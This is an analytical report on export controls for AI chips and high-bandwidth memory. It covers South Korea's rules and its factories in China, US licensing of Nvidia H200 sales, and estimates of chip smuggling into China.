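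Chips may also matter little to Beijing's decision whether to invade. An invasion would risk enormous casualties, sanctions and perhaps a war with the United States, and a government willing to accept all that would probably accept a chip shortage too. The absence of an attack so far doesn't settle the question, because any of these other risks could explain it. Deterrence is therefore a better reason for Taiwan to keep its best factories at home than to keep AI chips off its control list.

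## What does South Korea restrict, and why is it more reluctant?

South Korea matters to the joint limits because SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They had about 90% of the market when Washington first restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Strengthens Semiconductor Export Controls to China Including HBM*. If the controls had applied only to Micron, the American producer, Chinese chip designers could still have bought from almost all of the world's supply.

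The United States imposed the restriction on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and South Korea only complies with it. South Korea's reluctance mostly concerns its two memory companies' factories in China, which make ordinary memory rather than HBM.

### How the American memory control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls memory by how much data it can move for its size:

**memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack in square millimetres**

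Paragraph 3A090.c of the control list covers stacks with a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and BIS wrote in 2024 that every HBM stack then in production exceeded this. Each of the H200's six stacks supplies 800 gigabytes per second, so it would have to cover at least 400 square millimetres, about half the area of the logic die, to stay outside the control, and real stacks are much smaller. BIS chose density because designers could have avoided a limit on bandwidth alone, at little extra cost, by using more stacks that were each smaller and slower.

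The control applies to Korean factories because they use American equipment, which brings them under the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule. Since 31 December 2024, Samsung and SK hynix have needed a licence to send loose HBM to China, or to a company anywhere that is headquartered in China or has a Chinese ultimate parent. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial for Chinese companies and of approval for foreign companies' sites in China. The 2024 rule covered fewer countries than the controls on AI chips, so a non-Chinese buyer in Vietnam could get HBM without a licence as long as the seller didn't know it was going on to China.

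Stacks with a density below 3.3 can go to China without an individual licence, under strict conditions. The designer of the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, the seller must ship them straight to the packaging site, and the finished chip must generally stay below the limits for AI chips. A stack as fast as the H200's would need an area of more than 242 square millimetres to qualify, so the exception is useful only for slower memory.

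If the packaging company isn't American or from an allied country, it must send the finished chips back to the memory maker, which counts the stacks in them. Suppose Samsung ships 10,000 stacks and gets back chips containing 9,850. The 1.5% gap exceeds the 1% limit, so Samsung must resolve it before sending that designer or packager any more HBM. If it can't, it must report the discrepancy to BIS within 60 days of finding it.

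Once a packager has joined the stacks to a processor, this control no longer applies, and only the rules for the finished chip do. If Nvidia had delivered all 2 million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered, 12 million stacks would have entered China legally. Washington decides whether to license such sales, and Beijing decides whether to discourage them, so Seoul has very little influence on how much Korean memory reaches China this way.

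### What the two companies gave up

Washington had asked for Korean cooperation before it imposed the control. In September 2024 Alan Estevez, a senior Commerce Department official, said Korean companies should supply HBM to the United States and its allies rather than China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Urges South Korea to Develop HBM for US Alliance*. He also urged South Korea to join controls on quantum computing and chip-making equipment.

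SK hynix had little to lose. South Korea's trade ministry said most of the company's HBM went to Nvidia, Chiang and Chen reported for the trade publication DIGITIMES Asia. Samsung was more exposed because about 20% of its HBM exports went to China, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Imposes Export Controls on HBM from China*. The ministry said these were less advanced stacks that brought in a small part of Samsung's HBM revenue, and it predicted a limited impact. Asia Business Daily reported that the government also expected companies to reduce the damage by switching to export methods the American rule allowed.

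South Korea's chip exports to China then fell 22.5% year on year in January 2025 and 31.8% in February, to nearly US$4 billion. Silicon UK's *South Korea Sees China Chip Exports Slump* attributed the fall mostly to the HBM control, which would mean the ministry had badly underestimated the control's effect. But other memory sales had probably fallen too, because the figures cover chips of every kind and February's fall of almost US$2 billion seems too large for a fifth of one company's HBM exports.

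Experts quoted in The Korea Times' *US export ban on China-bound HBM likely to have mixed impact* (2024) thought the ban might help Korean chipmakers in the long run by slowing their Chinese rivals, although it would reduce demand for Korean chips. Since then, the AI boom has made memory scarce, which makes it easier to find other buyers for the chips that can't be sold to China.

### What South Korean law controls

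South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a licence for "strategic items", and the trade ministry lists them in a public notice. Unlike Taiwan's list, it already has an entry for AI chips. BKL's *Key Implications of the Proposed Amendments to the Public Notice* (2026), by the Korean law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, describes the entry as covering chips that meet two conditions:

- a total processing performance (TPP) of 6,000 or more
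- a data transfer rate to other chips of 600 gigabytes per second or more

The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and links that carry 900 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H800 had almost the same TPP, but Nvidia had slowed its links to 400 gigabytes per second to satisfy the American rules of 2022, so the Korean entry would not cover it. In July 2026 the ministry proposed dropping the condition on link speed from 1 September. That would close the same gap that BIS closed in 2023, though only American law would still control chips with a TPP between 4,800 and 6,000.

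The Korean entry depends on the chip's performance and doesn't single out China. It matters mostly for resellers and Samsung's foundry, which has already suspended some Chinese orders because of the US rule from November. BKL mentions no entry for HBM in its account of the revised list.

South Korea also has a catch-all control. It covers goods that a buyer might use for weapons of mass destruction or the means of delivering them, according to Yoon & Yang's *Key Considerations for Exporters Amid Heightened Enforcement of Strategic Item Controls* (2026). That test would be hard to apply to a memory stack for a commercial AI chip.

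| Goods sent from South Korea to a Chinese company in China | American licence | Korean licence |
|---|---|---|
| H200 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Yes |
| Data-centre AI chip with a TPP of 5,000 | Yes, with a presumption of denial | Only if the catch-all control applies |
| Loose HBM | Yes, usually with a presumption of denial | Only if the catch-all control applies |
| Ordinary memory | Only for restricted buyers or uses | Only if the catch-all control applies |

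A July 2024 amendment allows Seoul to go further by imposing export controls without waiting for an international group to agree on them. Seoul had not used this power by August 2025, according to Chambers' *Sanctions 2025* (2025).

South Korea has the legal means to restrict a large trading partner's imports, but has chosen not to use them against China as it has against Russia. The list of additional items that need a licence for Russia grew from 57 in 2022 to 1,402, and now includes construction machinery, batteries and machine tools. The proposed Korean form for classifying catch-all items lists Iran, Syria, Pakistan, Russia and Belarus as the possible destinations, but not China.

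South Korea's penalties are heavier than Taiwan's. Anyone who exports a strategic item without a licence faces up to five years in prison or a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. For 100 H200s at US$27,000 each, that fine could reach US$8.1 million, compared with about US$95,000 in Taiwan. If the purpose was weapons proliferation, the maximums rise to seven years or five times the value.

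Courts rarely impose penalties near these limits. *Illegal Export of Strategic Items* (2026), from the Korean law firm Yulchon, found that even large cases often end in suspended sentences or fines. In one case that Chambers describes, a man who had exported military parachutes without licences received a suspended one-year sentence and a fine of 20 million won, about US$14,000.

Customs enforcement is becoming stricter, however. Yoon & Yang report that officers detected 243 billion won (about US$174 million) of illegal strategic exports between January and May 2026. The customs service set up a permanent trade-security investigation division in February and works with American customs and homeland security investigators. This cooperation gives Washington some help with smugglers who do no business in the United States.

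### Xi'an, Wuxi and Dalian

Samsung and SK hynix make a large part of their ordinary memory in three Chinese cities. Some of it is DRAM, and the rest is NAND, which keeps data when the power is off and goes into phones and data-centre drives. Korea JoongAng Daily gave these shares in August 2026:

| Site | Company | Product | Share of the company's total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi'an | Samsung | NAND | 40% |
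| Wuxi | SK hynix | DRAM | 40% |
| Dalian | SK hynix | NAND | 30% |

These factories depend heavily on American machines, particularly etching tools from Applied Materials and Lam Research. The US government can therefore limit what Samsung makes in Xi'an by blocking American suppliers from shipping machines there, even if no Chinese company owns the machines.

SK hynix bought the Dalian business from Intel and took control of it shortly before the American equipment controls of October 2022. The United States at first exempted foreign-owned factories in China. In 2023 it expanded Samsung's and SK hynix's status as "validated end users", which let suppliers ship approved equipment to their factories without a licence for each delivery. The permission had no end date, so the companies could plan investments that take years to pay off.

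The Commerce Department announced in August 2025 that it would revoke this status, which it called a "Biden-era loophole". Annual licences with quantity limits replaced it at the end of the year. The department said it intended to license what the companies needed to run their existing factories, but nothing that would expand capacity or upgrade technology. The *경제안보 Review* (2026), published by the Center for Economic Security and Foreign Affairs in South Korea's foreign ministry, noted that Washington had given blanket approval for equipment in 2026.

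The line between running a factory and upgrading it is not very clear in practice. Samsung is converting Xi'an from NAND with about 200 layers of memory cells to a 286-layer product, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. More layers store more data in the same area and lower the cost. Samsung aimed to make 5,000 wafers of the new product a month in December 2026 and 40,000 a month a year later. SK hynix wants to move Dalian from 192 layers to 240 or more, and one source told Reuters that the company has permission for up to 240.

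Both companies said they were consulting Washington closely, and Samsung said its project complied with American rules and added no capacity. But Reuters could not establish how many of the necessary licences they had, and when asked, BIS cited the 2025 policy. Either Washington applies that policy less strictly than its wording suggests, or the companies are planning upgrades they may not be able to finish.

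### The empty cleanroom in Dalian

SK hynix finished a second factory building in Dalian, called Mod B, in 2023 but left it mostly empty because of a slump in the memory market. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, now wants to fill it. Korea JoongAng Daily cited Korean reports that Mod B would add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month and raise the site's capacity by half.

Solidigm tied this request to a project that Washington wanted. It was considering building two NAND factories in Marcy, New York, for about US$45 billion, and made them conditional on licences for Dalian, Reuters reported in *SK Hynix conditions new US factory on more US chip equipment exports*, published in The Standard. The company argued that the extra production in China would help pay for the American factories and serve customers until they opened.

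Executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick seemed keen on the investment. But in late October Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary for export controls, still opposed sending American tools to China to expand or upgrade production. The Treasury would also have had to waive its restrictions on investment in China, and it waited for the Commerce Department to decide.

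SK hynix argued that it would only be putting machines into an existing cleanroom, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* (2026). That argument is weak under a policy about capacity, because a factory that makes 50% more wafers has expanded even without a new building.

Solidigm gave up the New York site in early December. On 4 December the Dalian licences had still not been granted, according to The Straits Times' *SK Hynix drops plans for US$45 billion chip factory in New York*. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that a slowdown in the NAND market had contributed to the decision. Prices fell across all NAND products in November, and TrendForce expected supply to exceed demand in 2027. Solidigm might therefore have dropped the project even with the Dalian licences.

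In early November, the two sides were still negotiating a separate licence for the equipment SK hynix needs in 2027 just to keep its existing Dalian factory running. This request is the more urgent of the two because the current licence covers only 2026, though Commerce has said it intends to approve equipment for this purpose.

### What the three governments want

Seoul has avoided a public confrontation. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. push to tighten chip restrictions on China*, it sees the Dalian delay as part of the wider American effort to contain China and is working privately to resolve it. Seoul has joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on chip supply chains. It is also watching a bill in Congress to align allies' equipment controls, but had taken no concrete steps in response by November. In July it declined to send senior officials to an AI conference in Shanghai,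 but helped eight Korean companies exhibit there.

A senior official of South Korea's ruling party complained that Washington believes governments can steer decisions that belong to companies. The United States demands that South Korean companies build factories there and stop expanding in China, where they earn part of their money. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) argues that Washington has given too little weight to the companies' commercial interests. In May, the American think tank CNAS (2026) had advised Washington to speed up licensing decisions for priority projects with South Korea.

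Washington's position is more mixed than Kessler's, because the administration wants Korean investment as well as limits on China. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said that the Dalian plan needed White House approval to go ahead.

Beijing wants Korean companies to keep investing. In a commentary on the dispute, the state-run Global Times urged them not to accommodate American demands at the expense of their global operations. It argued that the United States gains factories and jobs while South Korea bears much of the cost. China has an obvious interest in this argument, but Korean officials and companies make a similar complaint about costs.

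### Do the factory limits hurt South Korea more than China?

The NAND market gives some support to the view that limits on the Korean factories help Chinese rivals. YMTC, China's largest NAND maker, had 38.5% of the Chinese market in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28% in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia reported in The Straits Times. Samsung's share fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK hynix's from 20% to 17%. Together they lost 5.5 percentage points while YMTC gained 10.5, so nearly half of YMTC's gain came from other suppliers, and limits on the Korean factories can't be the whole explanation.

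They also do very little to keep the technology out of China. YMTC already sells 232-layer NAND and small amounts of 294-layer NAND, while Dalian makes 192-layer NAND. If Washington holds Dalian back, Chinese customers can buy comparable chips from YMTC. NAND also isn't one of the inputs that limit China's output of AI chips.

However, the Korean companies have not lost much production so far. They make roughly the same share of their memory in China as they did before the 2022 controls, and in 2025 they invested considerably more there than in 2024, with investment in Wuxi doubling. Demand has been so strong that even older memory earns high margins. The limits would hurt more in a weak market, when Samsung and SK hynix would have to compete with YMTC on cost using older production lines.

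Washington also has longer-term reasons to refuse. American machines in Dalian would remain there if relations with China broke down, and Chinese engineers who learn to run them can later work for YMTC. But strict limits could help China's toolmakers. Reuters reported that Samsung and SK hynix had spent two years testing Chinese machines for their factories in China, although both denied any testing that violated American rules. If two of the world's leading memory makers adopted Chinese tools, the toolmakers would gain experience and a reputation that China could not easily buy.

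American limits on SK hynix's plant in Wuxi are probably the greatest risk to the United States itself, because they could leave less HBM for Nvidia. The plant makes 40% of SK hynix's DRAM, and Korean chipmakers can shift some production lines at home between ordinary DRAM and HBM. If the limits forced the plant to cut output, SK hynix might use more of its Korean capacity for ordinary DRAM.

The critics are probably right about NAND, then, though the damage to South Korea has been modest so far. Their argument doesn't apply to the HBM control. SK hynix sold little HBM to China and Samsung could find other buyers, while BIS judged that China's own AI chips depended on imported HBM. South Korea would therefore lose much less by supporting the memory control than by supporting limits on its factories.

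## Why does the United States license some AI chips for China?

The Trump administration argues that a complete ban on American chips mostly helps Huawei. It tried allowing sales of a fairly weak chip in 2025, and since January 2026 it has been willing to license the H200, but China has taken few of either. Each H200 contains six memory stacks of the kind that the United States stops Samsung from selling separately to most Chinese chip designers.

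### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia developed the H20 for China after Washington stopped sales of its H100 and H800 there in late 2023. The H100 can be 3.3 to 6.7 times as fast as the H20 at AI calculations, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, but the H20 outperformed most AI chips that China could make in volume. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308 and would last indefinitely.

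Sales of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped for about three months. In July 2025 the government began to license the H20 again, and in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD would give it 15% of the proceeds. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia said later that month that no regulation required this yet. In the quarter to October 2025 Nvidia sold only about US$50 million of H20s, according to VectorShift, a site that summarises earnings calls. Nvidia blamed the low sales on geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

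John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, objected to the July decision. The administration was comparing the H20 with the best American chips, and he thought it should compare it with the best chip China could make in volume. He proposed a limit set just above China's own abilities that would rise as they improved.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, which has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 and is far faster than the H20. Trump said the sales would keep American companies ahead by reducing demand for Chinese chips, according to Virginia Business' *US lawmakers want disclosure of license reviews for Nvidia H200 chip sales*. White House officials had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72, according to press reports quoted in a letter from the House Select Committee on China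 (2025). The officials expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

The number in each system's name is its number of chips. If the two systems perform equally, each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips does the work of 384 ÷ 72 ≈ 5.3 Huawei chips. Huawei can make up for weak chips by using more of them, but that requires a very large supply. Moolenaar replied that Huawei had got the chip behind these gains illegally, through shell companies that bought from Taiwanese and Korean suppliers. The Straits Times' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips* reported that he expected Huawei's next chip, made only in Chinese factories, to be worse.

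### What the January 2026 rule requires

The limits of 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth only determine which chips qualify. A chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule, so Nvidia can't design a new one for China just below the limits. The exporter must then certify that:

- its exports of the chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, will be no more than half of what American customers have received since the chip went on sale
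- the sale will not delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, or use foundry capacity that would otherwise make chips for Americans
- an independent American laboratory will test samples from every shipment in the United States, to confirm that the chips are no faster than declared
- the chips are not for military or weapons users or companies on the Entity List, and no such user will get remote access to them
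- the buyer has described its security and its checks on customers, and has named any remote users from China and seven other places

If the buyer rents out the chips, it also needs BIS's approval to pass on the weights of models trained on them to users the application didn't name. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.

The volume limit is looser than it looks. If American customers had received 1.6 million H200s since 2024, Nvidia could send 800,000 to China, even if they no longer wanted any. Each chip model has its own quota, so H200 sales don't reduce the number of MI325Xs that AMD may sell to China.

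BIS still presumes denial for H200s shipped to China from outside the United States and for those a Chinese company wants for a data centre in Malaysia. ByteDance therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s shipped from the United States to Shanghai than for the same chips in Malaysia.

### A tariff on chips passing through

The US government collects its 25% as an import tariff, so Nvidia must bring the chips from Taiwan into the United States and pay the tariff before shipping them to China. This route existed so that the government could collect the money, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The government presumably taxes the chips as imports because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

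On an H200 valued at US$27,000, the tariff is US$6,750. If Nvidia passes it on to buyers, the H200 becomes more expensive relative to Huawei's chips, which undermines the aim of winning customers from Huawei. The tariff also gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the policy put national security "for sale", according to Lokmat Times' *Trump's chip export move to China sparks bipartisan outcry* (2025).

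### Few of the approved chips arrived

Licence records are normally confidential, but Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to publish them on 19 November 2026. American companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). The records cover December 2025 to May 2026 and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

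If all the approved chips were H200s, their combined performance would be

879,000 × 15,832 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP.

Some of the chips were MI325Xs, but every eligible chip is below 21,000 TPP, so the total can't be much above 18.5 billion TPP. Even 13.9 billion is more than 1,100 times the limit in the remote-access rule.

The approvals don't show how many chips reached China. None had shipped as of May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that there had been very few shipments compared with the number of licences. Nvidia then reported US$2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter to 25 October. That would pay for about 89,000 H200s at US$27,000 each, but the sales also include other chips of the same generation.

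Most of the H200s sent to China seem to have stopped in Hong Kong. Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 were waiting there for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026).

| | Chips | Total TPP, if all were H200s |
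|---|---|---|
| Requested, December 2025 to May 2026 | 3.4 million | 53.8 billion |
| Approved in the same period | 879,000 | 13.9 billion |
| Reported waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | 600,000 | 9.5 billion |
| Paid for by Nvidia's licensed sales, quarter to 25 October | up to 89,000 | up to 1.4 billion |

The last two rows are hard to reconcile. At US$27,000 each, 600,000 chips would cost US$16.2 billion, almost seven times Nvidia's licensed sales for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the Reuters figure may be too high. Either way, the number that reached mainland users was probably in the tens of thousands, at most about a tenth of the number approved.

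The Chinese government limited imports to push technology companies towards Chinese processors. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery even before Nvidia stopped shipping. The US government may also have caused some of the early delay. *The H200 Paradox* (2026), a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, reported that the State Department had held up shipments for a security review.

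Nvidia announced on 17 November, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned five days earlier in a scandal involving a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Huang returned on 23 November, but in early December Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China, Eastland reported. The halt doesn't necessarily affect the chips already in Hong Kong. If they are there under valid licences, Beijing could let them in, which would increase China's supply by up to 9.5 billion TPP.

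### Would sales keep Chinese developers dependent?

Chinese companies prefer CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, and a developer that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its software. A developer that can buy H200s has less reason to switch, and Huawei then loses revenue and a customer that would have helped find faults in its products. Kessler made this argument in January when he said that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

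In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, which hurt the American industry. He thinks chip controls are having a similar effect, and points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

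But the United States was approving H200 sales for most of that half-year. China's import limits could explain Huawei's growth just as well as American controls could. The satellite parallel also holds only if customers can find suppliers outside American control. Foreign satellite makers could do without American parts, but TSMC and the Korean memory makers need American machines to make AI chips.

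The effect on Huawei also depends on whether it can make enough chips to meet demand. Suppose China buys 100 H200s. If Huawei then sells and makes 100 fewer comparable chips, China's total computing power stays about the same, but if Huawei can still sell everything it makes, China has 100 more chips. The size of China's H200 orders suggests that Huawei couldn't meet demand and that H200s would mostly have added to China's total computing power.

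Beijing has kept out American chips that Chinese companies wanted, so it seems to take the prospect of dependence seriously. That is some evidence for the administration's view that chip sales can make China dependent. Beijing's refusal is also the policy's main practical problem, because sales can't create dependence unless Beijing lets the chips in, and it has little reason to do that when Washington openly says dependence is the goal.

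### Revenue and older chips

Advocates of selling also say that foreign revenue pays for American research. Huang estimated in late 2025 that China could be worth about US$50 billion a year to Nvidia, which is about 11% of its revenue at the current rate. However, in its best recent quarter in China, Nvidia earned only US$2.4 billion there, about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China*. Nvidia's profit that quarter was US$65.3 billion. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, said Nvidia had so many unfilled orders for its newest chips that the November restrictions wouldn't reduce its revenue. Research funding is therefore a weak argument for selling to China while AI chips are scarce, though it would become stronger if demand fell.

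The administration also says the chips are generations behind the latest technology, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). The H200 is generations behind Nvidia's current Vera Rubin chips, but a group of Democratic senators called it "vastly more capable" than anything China could make. They also quoted the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had said its lack of advanced American-designed chips was its biggest obstacle to competing with American companies.

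"Vastly" is probably too strong, since *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* found the H200 only marginally ahead of the Ascend 910C. But if Moolenaar is right that Huawei owed that performance to foreign suppliers, a chip made entirely in China would be a fairer comparison. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's, and that the gap could widen to 17 times by 2027. He attributed much of the gap to American and allied controls. His figures support a ban on Nvidia's newest chips, but they are of little use in judging the H200.

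Small sales can still matter. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, made this case in *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), after Kessler had played down the early shipments. BIS's own numbers support it. A company with 10,000 H200s has about 158 million TPP, 13 times the amount at which BIS now requires a licence for remote access. It is difficult to see why BIS should worry about Chinese use of that much computing power in a Malaysian data centre but not in a Chinese one, where American officials can check much less.

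### Which buyers count as military

The January rule excludes military users, but Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of companies it links to China's military. They account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31%. Being on that list doesn't by itself exclude a company under the rule, because BIS applies its own definition of a military user. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, doubted that the Commerce Department had done any serious security review. Commerce replied that the rule adds significant security requirements, and Nvidia said the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes.

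Meeks cited the Export Control Reform Act, which makes it American policy to restrict exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential. In a letter reported in Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China’s military edge*, he noted that the Justice Department had recently called chips like the H200 "integral to modern military applications". He also raised smuggling at a January hearing, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200 chips to China* (2026).

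The rule's safeguards depend heavily on what the buyer tells the exporter. A laboratory in the United States can confirm a chip's speed before export but can't check who uses it afterwards. Even honest answers about the chips' users wouldn't cover the Chinese army's purchases of civilian AI models.

### The same market, closed to allies

By May 2026 Tencent had American approval to buy 150,000 Nvidia H200 chips. Since November, Chinese phone companies have needed an American licence to have TSMC make a modest phone processor. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms* reported both the approvals and the new foundry limits.

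Taiwanese and Korean companies earn money from licensed H200s. TSMC makes the logic dies, and 879,000 H200s would contain about 5.3 million memory stacks, many of them probably Korean. But the companies earn this money by supplying Nvidia, while TSMC and Samsung lose business from Chinese chip designers that compete with Nvidia. Nvidia could even backfill for US allies by selling H200s to replace chips that TSMC may no longer make for Chinese customers.

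Licensing also makes it harder for allied governments to justify new laws. Opponents of Taiwan's planned permit requirement can now ask why a trader should risk five years in prison over a chip that Washington is prepared to license. The United States would answer that a licensed sale to a vetted buyer is different from smuggling, and Taiwan could issue permits on the same terms. But BIS doesn't offer those terms to sellers shipping from Taiwan.

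In December 2025, Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Commerce Department to assess allies' reactions before it approved any licences. Congress may soon demand more from those allies. According to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), the Match Act, as introduced, would give the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers of chip-making equipment 150 days to match American restrictions, after which BIS would have to extend American controls to their machines.

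### The AI Overwatch Act

Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act in December 2025, shortly after the H200 decision. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported that his committee approved it 42 to 2 in January, despite a prominent opponent in the White House. The bill would write important security conditions from the January rule into law, so BIS could no longer drop them on its own.

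*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the original version would also require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, and that Congress could block a licence with a joint resolution. Congress would rarely stop a sale that the president wanted, because the president can veto the resolution and an override needs two-thirds of both houses. Congress would at least learn of large approvals before the chips left.

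The version now before Congress would also ban selling China chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one. Neither ban would cover the H200, which is a generation older. It is also unclear whether the 30-day review will remain in the final text.

Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the bill needed, agreed on 3 December to include it in the annual defence bill, which both houses still have to pass. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, and Trump has repeatedly said that China should not get Blackwell chips. But in 2025 Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, much as the January rule now protects American orders. If the new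 bill passes with only the Blackwell ban, BIS can keep licensing H200s, and whether more of them reach China will depend on Nvidia and Beijing.

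## How do restricted chips and computing still reach Chinese users?

Few of the H200s that Washington approved for China have reached users there, but smugglers had probably already delivered far more computing power. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the American research institute Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025. At 15,832 TPP per H100, that is about 10.4 billion TPP. It would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power, and three times that of the H20s China imported before Washington restricted them in April 2025.

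Restricted computing reaches Chinese users mainly through diversion, in which a company in a permitted country buys servers that then go on to China, and through rented remote access to chips that stay abroad. Diversion breaks American law, but lawyers still disagree about whether renting access broke it before November 2026.

### How many chips get through

There are no public sales figures for smuggled chips, so every estimate starts from the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found. Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them.

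One estimate starts from public allegations about chips that left legal supply chains, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. The share of smuggling that is detected is little more than an educated guess, with a middle value of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%. For example, if 150,000 H100-equivalents remained after the reduction, a detection rate of 25% would imply a total of 600,000, while 10% would imply 1.5 million and 80% fewer than 190,000.

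The other estimate starts from the resale market in China, where selling these chips is legal and reporters have found many of the sellers. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the likely sales of each (204 to 12,000 chips a year), then added an allowance for buyers who bypass the market. The median estimate was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the diversion cases.

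| | Earlier estimate, chips | Epoch AI, chips | Epoch AI, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000), CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000), ChinaTalk | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million), ChinaTalk | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

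The brackets give 90% ranges. Computing power grew faster than the number of chips because smugglers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in 2025.

The three estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent. CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to estimate about 140,000 chips in 2024. The newsletter ChinaTalk projected that figure into 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for its resale estimate. Epoch AI also acknowledges that averaging its two estimates narrowed the combined range and raised the median. The lower end is better supported, since public allegations alone total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents.

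China's customs records show US$3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia's show only US$0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chip smuggling could explain the gap of more than US$3 billion, but two countries' records can also differ when goods pass through a third port.

None of these estimates covers 2026. Prosecutors broke up several large smuggling networks that year, which should have reduced the trade. But few of the legal H200s that might have replaced smuggled chips arrived.

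### The Super Micro case

In the largest American prosecution, the authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, on 19 March 2026 and also charged two of his colleagues. Prosecutors allege that the three diverted Nvidia servers to China in 2024 and 2025 through Taiwan and South-East Asian intermediaries, and used false documents and dummy equipment to pass audits, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*.

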